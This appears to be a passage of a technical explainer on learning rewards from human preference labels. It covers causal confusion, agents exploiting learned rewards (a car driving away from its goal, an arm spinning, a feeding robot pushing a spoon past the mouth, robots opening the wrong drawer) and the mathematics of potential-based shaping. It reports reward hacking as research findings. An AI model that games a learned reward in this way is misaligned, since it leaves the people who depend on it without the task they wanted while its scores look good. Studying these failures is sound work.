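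In two late runs, the car earned similar learned returns for approaching the goal and for driving away from it. In run 950, it spent 57 steps in the corridor far from the goal, 39 steps nearer to it and 104 steps within 1.16 units of it, which gives a return of 62.7 at the rewards in the table. In run 975, the goal was behind the car, which drove straight ahead for all 200 steps and earned 50.8. Both runs were in the agent's top tenth by learned return.

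Discounting reverses the order of the two runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving away for 200 steps gives a total reward of 22.0, discounted to the start of the run. If the car in run 950 approached the goal and then stayed there, its discounted total is only 13.8, because the large rewards come late. A car with the goal behind it therefore gets more discounted reward by driving away than by making a trip to the goal that takes as long as the one in run 950, and turning round would make the trip even longer.

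If the goal is more than about 7.5 units above or below the starting line, the car must leave the corridor to come within 5.84 units of it. The car then incurs a penalty of about 0.5 per step before it receives any reward for being near the goal.

### Why the sign can change

Facing the goal can become the more highly rewarded behaviour even if the successful run in the example above stays the same. Suppose that the failed car doesn't get stuck, but wanders with its back to the goal for 150 steps and faces it for the other 50. The average for facing the goal rises to 18/68, or 0.26, and the average for facing away falls to 12/162, or 0.07. The sign of the incidental reward therefore depends on how the unsuccessful runs fail. That depends on the obstacles and on the agent that produced the recordings. Without obstacles, a car that drove straight at its goal would reach it, and successful runs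 would need no detours. A pilot agent that seldom got stuck would leave few recordings of a stationary car facing its goal.

Bewley and Lecue based their explanation on the finished tree and did not rerun the experiment with other starting positions or without the obstacles. The recordings alone cannot account for the failure, because a car trained with oracle labels on the same recordings drove as well as the pilot. The oracle applied the true reward exactly, whereas the participants judged by eye. In the oracle experiment, the program also updated its estimates after every 60 labels and favoured runs whose returns looked high or uncertain, which helps to correct overestimates. The survey showed pairs chosen at random, and Bewley and Lecue think it would probably have worked better with the oracle experiment's selection method.

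The contrast between the two signs has the same limitation. The reward for facing the goal came from oracle labels on the agent's own runs, and the reward for facing away came from survey labels on the pilot's runs, so both the source of the labels and the source of the runs changed.

*CIVIL* (2025), a study of robots that imitate people, shows that relying on an incidental feature does not affect a linear model's performance as long as the correlation also holds at test time. In RoboCar, facing away from the goal correlated with success because of detours around obstacles, and this correlation no longer held once the new agent simply drove away from its goal.

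### The maze with a reward that was too large

The survey labels led to a simpler error in FoodLava. The food occupies 4 per cent of the maze, but a single high-reward leaf covered the upper third. The agent learned to navigate most of the maze but then had no incentive to go on to the food. It scored poorly because stopping in the upper third outside the lava brings a true reward of 0 per step.

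Bewley and Lecue again suspect causal confusion. Most of the pilot's runs that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the labels barely distinguished reaching that area from finishing the task. Runs that entered the upper third but stayed away from the food would have helped distinguish the two, but the pilot had learned from the true reward and rarely produced them.

The error was much smaller with oracle labels on the same recordings. One area of high reward extended too far vertically, and some of the agent's runs ended just below the food.

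### Fixing the reward too early

Bewley and Lecue expected that an error like rewarding the car for facing away from the goal would be less likely to persist with online labels, because the judge could mark down the behaviour it caused. But the judge can correct the reward only while the program is collecting labels, and their online experiments with a person showed the consequences of stopping too soon.

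In the first attempt, the person gave all 600 labels during the first 100 training runs. The reward then stayed fixed for another 300 runs in the maze and 100 with the lunar lander. Both agents quickly reached a high learned return, but once the reward was fixed, their true return gradually fell. In the maze, the area of highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped outside the food. Good landings and crashes both bring the lander close to the ground, and the learned reward was high there at any speed. The lander therefore descended fast and crashed.

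In the second attempt, the person spread the same number of labels over 300 of the 400 maze runs and 190 of the 200 lander runs. The area of highest reward in the maze shrank until it lay inside the food area. The lander's new reward favoured a slow descent and penalised a downward speed above 0.55, so the agent slowed as it approached the ground. Both agents came close to the pilot's true return, and neither got worse.

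This is good evidence that later labels can repair a reward, but it comes from one person and one run per condition, and that person had already seen the first attempt fail. For the lander, only ten runs remained after the reward was fixed, compared with 100 in the first attempt, so the agent had much less time to exploit any remaining error.

Stopping the labels after 100 runs did not always cause trouble. In the maze, an oracle also gave 600 labels over the first 100 runs. In the repeat that Bewley and Lecue describe in detail, the area of highest reward began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, while the food begins at 8 in both directions. The program reached this final boundary only between the eighth and tenth of its ten batches.

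The rest of that tree was less accurate. It had no test at the edge of the lava, and directly below the food it gave 0.848 per step where the true reward was 0. The agent could still earn more by entering the food area, where the reward was 1.10, and by about run 250 it was spending most of its time there. An agent can therefore perform well despite an unintended reward on the way to the goal if the reward at the goal is higher.

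Christiano and colleagues had already found a similar problem in 2017, when they collected labels only at the start of training. As the agent improved, it encountered situations that those labels did not cover, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

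New labels are of limited use if the program cannot revise its earlier conclusions. The original method for growing reward trees extended the existing tree after each update, and Bewley and colleagues found that this could leave poor early choices in place. Their later version builds a new tree from all the labels each time. The tree's tests still tend to change less over time, because each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the data.

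A similar approach reduces the problem in language models without eliminating it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied overoptimisation, in which a model scores highly on a learned reward without producing answers that people would prefer. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and used it to train the language model. The labels came from a much larger reward model instead of human judges.

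The learned rewards became more reliable with each round, and combining the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. But for most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method Wolf and colleagues used.

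## How training on a confused reward leads the agent away from the data

A learned reward is most reliable on trajectories like those the judges compared, but training can produce different ones. The agent tries many behaviours and repeats those that earn the most learned reward. Some behaviours earn reward because they accomplish the task, and others because the learned reward overvalues an incidental feature. If displaying the feature earns more than accomplishing the task, the agent exaggerates the feature and eventually reaches states that no recorded trajectory contains. In those states the feature may no longer accompany success, but the agent is still rewarded for it.

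The average learned reward per step under a policy $\pi$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - R]$$

The learned reward is the sum of the true reward and an error. Fitting keeps the error small on the recorded trajectories. Training the agent then raises the learned reward, which it can do by increasing either the true reward or the error.

Even a small error in the learned reward can lead the agent away from the data. Suppose the learned reward for a robot arm is minus the distance to a target, plus 0.05 times the speed of the joints. If no speed in the data exceeds 4, the speed term adds at most 0.2 per step and rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 earns 5 per step from the speed term, which outweighs the penalty for staying a few units away from the target.

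Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a bound on the damage from a substitute reward whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho > 0$ over the states and actions that some starting policy visits. In their traffic simulation, average speed is such a substitute, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When they trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

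For any policy that visits only states and actions the starting policy also visits, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\hat r}}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ are the new policy's gains in average true and substitute reward over the starting policy, and the $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy. $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time taken up by each state-action pair. A pair that takes up 0.01 per cent of the starting policy's time and 10 per cent of the new policy's adds about 100 to $\chi^2$.

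Suppose the substitute reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and rises by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.70 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 25, the bound is −0.75, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. The bound gives no guarantee for states that the starting policy never visits.

### Three robots that earned high rewards for the wrong behaviour

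Tien and colleagues followed this process in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot must repeatedly scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert agent on the true reward, then recorded its trajectories while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. An oracle labelled every pair among 40, 120 or 324 of these trajectories, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labels. They fitted a neural network to the labels and trained a new agent for a million steps, using the network's output as the reward.

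The table shows the results with the most labels, averaged over three repeats. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test labels | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
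| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward has the higher learned return and the lower true return. The training algorithm therefore worked, and the problem was the reward. More labels helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent. In Reacher, the success rate never exceeded 10 per cent, and the true return was much worse with 52,326 labels than with 780.

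The same comparison can also show that the learned reward is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal must run, the agent trained on the largest set of labels succeeded in 33 per cent of runs, against 86 per cent for the expert. Under the learned reward, the agent's return was 191 and the expert's was 816, so the reward ranked the two correctly and the training algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input the reward network received directly.

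In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. Spinning took the speed far beyond anything in the recordings. The learned reward also had the wrong sign for one coordinate of the distance to the target, and it rewarded torque at one joint, although the true reward penalises torque at both. The learned reward still correctly ranked a successful reach above a run in which the arm only folded up.

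In Feeding, the learned reward relied on the signed difference in position and kept rising at nearly the same rate past the mouth, so the robot moved its spoon into the person's head and even behind it. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints, so the robot held its tool near the itch and turned the last section of the arm in circles.

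### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the network. They first removed distractors, which are input features that don't affect the true reward. For Reacher these were the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The agent performed far better without them, and its performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the network had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and the signed difference between spoon and mouth, a feature the true reward does use. A list of irrelevant features would not have revealed this problem.

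Mistaken or noisy labels also made agents much worse while the reward's test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave more weight to the end of a run, skipped pairs of poor runs, or picked the wrong run 10 per cent of the time. A reward with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to a worse agent than one with 98.5 per cent accuracy that was fitted to fewer labels. Adding more noisy labels could lower the agent's performance, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just below 3 per cent.

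This is consistent with the proof by Skalse and colleagues that noisy labels can be more informative than perfect ones, because that proof assumes unlimited comparisons that cover every possible trajectory. With a limited set of trajectories, noise adds errors to labels that already leave the reward ambiguous.

A reward can also fail because it lacks a feature that matters. When the reward network for Feeding had no information about where the food was, the agent succeeded in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent when it did. (The second figure is well above the 60 per cent in the table, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.) Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of runs even though it could not observe the food, so information that the agent does not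 need may still be essential for the reward.

In Itch Scratching, the network had all the information it needed but could not combine it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. More labels, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce an agent that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input named "scratched" that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that hold throughout a run, and so never learned a rule in which each feature matters only in certain situations.

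Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest set of labels. In Reacher with the same number of labels, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 labels, larger networks did worse.

### Measuring how far the agent has moved

To measure the shift, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish steps in the recorded trajectories from steps taken by the new agent. They used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The table shows the sum of the divergences in both directions.

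| Task and fault | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding: reward network has no information about the food | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding: noisy labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Itch Scratching: no "scratched" input | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Itch Scratching: distractors present | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Feeding: distractors present | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Reacher with 52,326 labels: noisy labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The divergence rises in the first four rows and falls in the last two, so it is a useful but unreliable sign of trouble. Even a good agent moves away from these recordings, because many of them are mostly random actions.

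Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, first on the recorded states and then on the states that agents visited during training. In Feeding, the reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the recorded states (0.136, compared with 0.165 for the reward fitted to perfect labels) but farther from it on the visited states (0.164, compared with 0.130). Similarly, a larger network's reward was closer than a smaller network's on the recorded states but farther on the visited states.

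### Why a penalty for leaving the data can fail

The obvious remedy, penalizing the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, made the agents worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. They subtracted a multiple of the estimated divergence from the learned reward, testing four strengths between 0.01 and 10.

Tien and colleagues trained the classifier in advance and did not update it while the agent learned. Like the learned reward, the classifier makes errors on states it has never encountered. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty by finding new states that the classifier mistakes for recorded ones. The researchers conclude that the penalty gave the agent one more thing to exploit.

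Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a classifier that they kept retraining on the agent's latest behaviour. When the agent moves to a state that the classifier wrongly treats as familiar, that state soon becomes a training example of unfamiliar behaviour. One test simulated diabetes treatment with a substitute reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The starting policy's true reward, in thousands, was −72.6, and an agent trained without a penalty scored −599. With the penalty, the agent scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward.

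Penalising unfamiliar actions instead of unfamiliar states did not improve on the starting policy in this task. An agent can choose a slightly smaller dose of insulin each time and bring the patient's glucose to a dangerous level, even though every dose looks normal. The difference between unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states also matters for any robot whose small deviations add up.

Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of retraining the classifier, because Laidlaw and colleagues also used a different penalty formula, started from policies that were already reasonable, and mostly used handwritten rewards instead of rewards fitted to preferences.

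Tien and colleagues also tried adding new labels. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest agent, had the oracle compare them with each other and with the old ones, and briefly retrained both the reward and the agent. At the end, the reward still had very low test error and the agent still performed poorly. Labels on the latest behaviour repaired the reward in Bewley and Lecue's maze and lunar lander, but this result shows that they don't do so in every task.

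### Robots trained on rewards from vision-language models

Camera images add many more incidental features. Hwang and colleagues fitted a reward to images from a simulated pushing task in which every preferred run had a blue background and every rejected run had a grey one. When they swapped the colours, the reward predicted only 23 per cent of labels correctly, and 11 per cent in a similar task with a wall. Random guessing would have got 50 per cent right, so the background determined most of the predictions.

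Researchers now often use a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, instead of fitting a new reward for each task. The model receives a video of the robot and a written instruction, and returns a score. *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) trained such models on large collections of robot recordings and found that none of the existing models it tested did well across all tasks. *Robometer* (2026) introduced another model and reported that RoboReward gave many false positives when robots trained on it.

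In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on both models. The robot had to open the middle drawer when the upper one was already partly open. Before training, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened the upper one instead in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
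|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase, 1.6 points, is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on task completion. Success also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have concluded that the reward was working.

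Robometer's accuracy would have been equally reassuring. A random success scored higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. These made up only about 17 per cent of all failures, and Robometer separated successes from the remaining failures about 91 per cent of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

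$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The robot did not have to discover a new behaviour for this to happen, because it already opened the wrong drawer in one run out of seven. Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a known formula for training that balances reward against staying close to the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under that trade-off gives each trajectory a probability

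$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\hat r(\tau)$ is the score of the whole trajectory and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. As optimisation begins, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all runs. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both outcomes should increase at the expense of the rest.

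In a rough calculation where every run gets the average score of its kind and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. After actual training, the figures were 27 and 25 per cent. The value of $\beta$ is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that a reward can make a failure more common without scoring it above success.

Luo and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube lay nearby. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube came from one of the two positions, an incidental feature. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often when that cube was in the favoured position, and the error rose from 20 to 69 per cent of runs. They predicted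 no increase in the two other arrangements, where the error disappeared.

An incidental feature can also make a robot worse at a task than it was before training. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained a physical robot arm to stack cups. Because some cups in the scene were already stacked, Robometer scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved anything. After training, the robot succeeded in one of 20 trials (5 per cent), down from nine of 20 (45 per cent). Success fell even though the reward also included a person's label of success or failure for each training run.

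In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such evaluators, including current general-purpose models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. None reliably detected when a robot undid its own progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best combined score for precision and recall, detected 24 per cent of these setbacks. Placing an object in the wrong location was especially hard to detect, since it looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. This benchmark measures the rewards, not the robots trained on them, and a reward's accuracy may not predict how well the robot performs. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.40), which could have been due to chance, between how well a reward ranked recorded runs and how often the trained robot succeeded.

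Most large robot datasets consist mainly of successful runs, so they contain few examples of robots moving without making progress. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues added five to ten runs per task, most of them failures, to Robometer's training data. The average success rate over three tasks rose from 40 per cent with the original reward to between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on where the added runs came from. But with 20 added runs of the robot's own policy per task, the reward ranked recorded runs less accurately than it had with none, possibly because the extra data also meant longer training.

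## When a reward for facing the goal leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and when it replaces it

An agent rewarded for an incidental feature sometimes still does its task. The car that was rewarded for facing its goal still drove there, whereas the robot arm that spun instead of reaching for its target earned more reward by spinning. In a simple task, one can calculate which behaviour earns the most reward. This depends on the form and size of the extra reward, and on whether the run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

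### Extra reward that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best, however large the extra reward is. It gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before a step, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent trains on the sum of the true reward and $F$.

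Suppose the potential is 1 when the car faces the goal and 0 when it does not, and the discount factor is 0.99. The car earns 0.99 when it turns towards the goal and loses 1 when it turns away. It also loses 0.01 for each step it keeps facing the goal. If the car turns towards the goal and then stands still forever, these small losses have a discounted total of 0.99, which cancels what it earned by turning. If it turns towards the goal and immediately away again, the discounted loss also cancels the gain.

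The proof consists of writing out the discounted sum of the extra reward over the first $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In an infinite run, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts the expected returns of all policies by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves the result another way and points out that it also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters in practice because training seldom finds the best policy.

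*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the last term may not vanish if the potential can grow without limit. If a run ends when the agent reaches a certain state, the potential of that state must be zero for the term to vanish. If a run simply stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ is left over, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains. For a car with 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^{200}$ is 0.13, so the facing potential would add 0.13 to the return of a car that faces the goal at the end, however long it had faced it before.

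Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorem also assumes the potential stays the same throughout training. A reward that a program keeps refitting to new labels does not meet this assumption. The theorem also concerns only the best policy and does not guarantee that an agent will find it quickly or safely.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, so the theorem is often summarised as saying that shaping preserves the best policy "if and only if" it has this form. *Robusta* (2021) states the converse as follows. For any extra reward without this form, there is some task, meaning a true reward and rules of movement, in which every policy that is best with the extra reward is worse than the best policy without it. An extra reward of another form therefore can't be guaranteed to preserve the best policy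 in every task, but it may still do no harm in a particular one.

### A payment for every step

Reward learning usually produces a reward for each step on which the feature is present, like the 0.8 per step for facing the goal in the earlier example of a reward tree. No potential can reproduce such a reward. Suppose the car receives $b$ for every step on which it faces the goal and nothing otherwise. When the car stands still, $s'$ equals $s$, so $F = -(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$. For this to equal $b$ when the car faces the goal and zero when it faces elsewhere, the potential must be $-b/(1-\gamma)$ in the first case and zero in the second. Turning towards the goal would then incur a penalty of $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.99 if $b$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The learned reward includes no such penalty, so nothing offsets what the car accumulates by standing still while facing the goal.

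Whether the reward for facing the goal changes the best policy then depends on its size. The thresholds below are derived from the definition of the return, not from experiments.

Take first a task in which the car receives 1 for reaching the goal and the run ends. The car faces the goal from the start, and it can drive there or wait. If it arrives on step $k$, it earns $b$ on each of the $k-1$ steps before that and 1 on arrival. Its discounted return is

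$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If $b$ is less than $1-\gamma$, the bracket is positive and the return falls as $k$ grows, so the car should arrive as soon as it can. If $b$ is greater, the bracket is negative and every delay raises the return, so the car should never arrive. This threshold does not depend on the distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward for facing the goal of just over 1 per cent of the goal's reward is enough to make never arriving the best behaviour.

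Without discounting, the return is $(k-1)b + 1$, which grows with every step of delay for any positive $b$. If the run also has a time limit and the car can observe the time, its best plan is to wait until there is just enough time left to reach the goal. The car would succeed in every run but take as long as possible, so its success rate alone would not reveal the problem.

Designers often subtract a small penalty $c$ for each step before arrival. This replaces $b$ with $b - c$ in the formula and raises the threshold to $c + 1 - \gamma$. With a penalty of 0.05 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward for facing the goal does no harm if it is below 0.06.

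The threshold falls if the car must face away from the goal to reach it, for instance to get round an obstacle. Suppose the detour takes $m$ steps and the car earns no reward for facing the goal on any of them. The trip is worth $\gamma^{m-1}$, and it beats standing still only if $b$ is less than $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{m-1}$. For a trip of 70 steps, the threshold is about 0.005 instead of 0.01.

These numbers also illustrate the "only if". A reward of 0.005 for facing the goal leaves the best policy unchanged when the way is clear and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. If the reward for reaching the goal were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.001, and the same reward for facing it would make the car stand still forever.

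### Why runs of fixed length are more forgiving

Now suppose that the run always lasts $T$ steps and the car receives 1 for every step it spends at the goal. If it faces the goal for $n$ steps on the way and then stays there, it earns more than a car that never arrives by

$$(1-b)\sum_{t=n}^{T-1}\gamma^t$$

This is positive whenever $b$ is less than 1, whatever the discount factor, because each step at the goal replaces a step of waiting. If the car also received the facing reward at the goal, waiting would never be better, however large that reward was.

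The table compares discounted returns in the two tasks for a car that can reach the goal in 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the second task, a run lasts 200 steps.

| Payment for facing, per step | Goal pays once and ends the run: drive there | Goal pays once and ends the run: stand and face it | Goal pays on every step: drive there | Goal pays on every step: stand and face it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
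| 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 68.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 68.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.52 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 43.3 |
| 1.2 | 21.7 | 120 | 90.2 | 103.9 |

Bewley and Lecue's car belongs to the second type, because its runs have a fixed length and it can stay at the goal and keep collecting reward. The true reward is 1.45 higher per step at one unit from the goal than at ten units. So even if a reward for facing the goal stopped on arrival, it would have to exceed 1.45 per step to make waiting ten units away better. This may be why the reward for facing the goal did not stop the online agents from driving well.

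A reward for facing away is more dangerous, because the car loses it by driving to the goal. In the tree fitted to the survey labels, facing away earned up to 0.254 per step, about 41 per cent of the 0.613 earned at the goal. This is well below the formula's threshold, but the formula assumes that the car keeps collecting the reward on the way to the goal.

Suppose instead that the car earns nothing on the way. Without discounting, the trip is worthwhile if it takes at most 117 of the 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 70 steps. The car's successful trip in run 950 took 96 steps, which is between these limits, so driving away was better only with discounting.

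### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent can also collect reward without end if the reward is for making progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to the passage that Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Later accounts sometimes place the circles around the goal.)

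If the goal is far away, a bicycle on such a circle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to it during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. It earns reward for the first half and gets no penalty for the second.

Klassen's slides simplify the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right, a step right followed by a step left gives 2 − 1 = 1. By going back and forth for long enough, the agent can collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right, a step right still adds 3, but a step left subtracts 3. Going back and forth once then gives −2, the same as without shaping.

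Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind in small grid worlds where an agent had to find the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The bonus paid for increases in potential and ignored decreases:

$$F_N(s, s') = \max\big(0,\; \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

The potential was based on the straight-line or shortest-path distance to the goal. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118 with the straight-line version. Repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 2.0, which is more than the 0.8 or so that reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth at the start of the run. None of the agents in 20 runs with such a bonus learned the task, as the calculation would suggest, although the failure rate alone does not show that all of them were going back and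 forth.

Rewards that people give directly can create the same loops. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone studied agents whose human trainers rewarded or punished them as they acted. The trainers tended to give more reward than punishment, so an agent could earn more by repeating a rewarded sequence of actions than by reaching the goal and ending the run. Knox and Stone called these sequences positive circuits. In 2012 they reported that such agents needed to discount future rewards heavily in tasks that end at the goal.

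The threshold $1-\gamma$ helps to explain this. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is better only if the reward for each step is more than half the reward for reaching the goal. But discounting this heavily also makes a reward of 1 on the twentieth step worth about two millionths at the start, so the agent depends almost entirely on what the trainer rewards along the way.

### When people reward the means as well as the end

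The learned rewards in the earlier examples were higher for facing the goal because facing it happened to accompany success. A person may also prefer a run because the car is facing the goal, knowing that it will probably arrive soon.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot that moves on a grid and receives reward only for reaching the top right corner. If neither of two recorded paths reaches the corner, both earn zero reward, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge would have no preference. A real judge would probably choose the path that moves towards the corner. To account for this choice, the learned reward has to be higher for squares nearer the corner.

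Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value. A state's reward reflects how much the designer wants that state for its own sake, while its value reflects the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. They use a three-state example to show that conflation can do harm. It might seem harmless because it rewards the agent for being in states that people consider promising, which could lead the agent to do the task as a person would.

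The agent begins in the common state, which pays 0. The next state is the instrumental goal, a necessary stage on the way, which pays −1. The last is the terminal goal, which is what the designer wants and pays a large reward $M$. On each step, the agent chooses to move or to stay:

- From the common state, a move succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise the agent remains where it is.
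- From the instrumental goal, a move always leads to the terminal goal, but the agent can also stay for as long as it likes.
- From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state.

The score is the average reward per step over an endless run. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal, so a round trip takes an average of 102 steps and earns a reward of 19. That is about 0.19 per step, the best possible score. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal scores −1, the worst possible.

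Now suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is $M/20 = 1$ instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 per step, whereas a round trip earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent that maximises the learned reward therefore never leaves the instrumental goal, and its true average reward is −1 per step.

For these numbers, the threshold is a learned reward of 20/101, or about 0.2, at the instrumental goal, which is 1 per cent of the reward at the terminal goal. Below this threshold, the learned reward can be wrong without changing the best policy. For example, a learned reward of 0.1 would be 1.1 too high, but the agent would still make the round trip.

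### How little conflation is enough

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the number $\beta$, greater than 0 and at most 1, for which

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and $V_*$ is the value of each state when the agent behaves optimally. Value is relative, so it measures how much more reward the agent collects in the long run by starting in one state than in another. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the learned reward, which does not affect the best policy.

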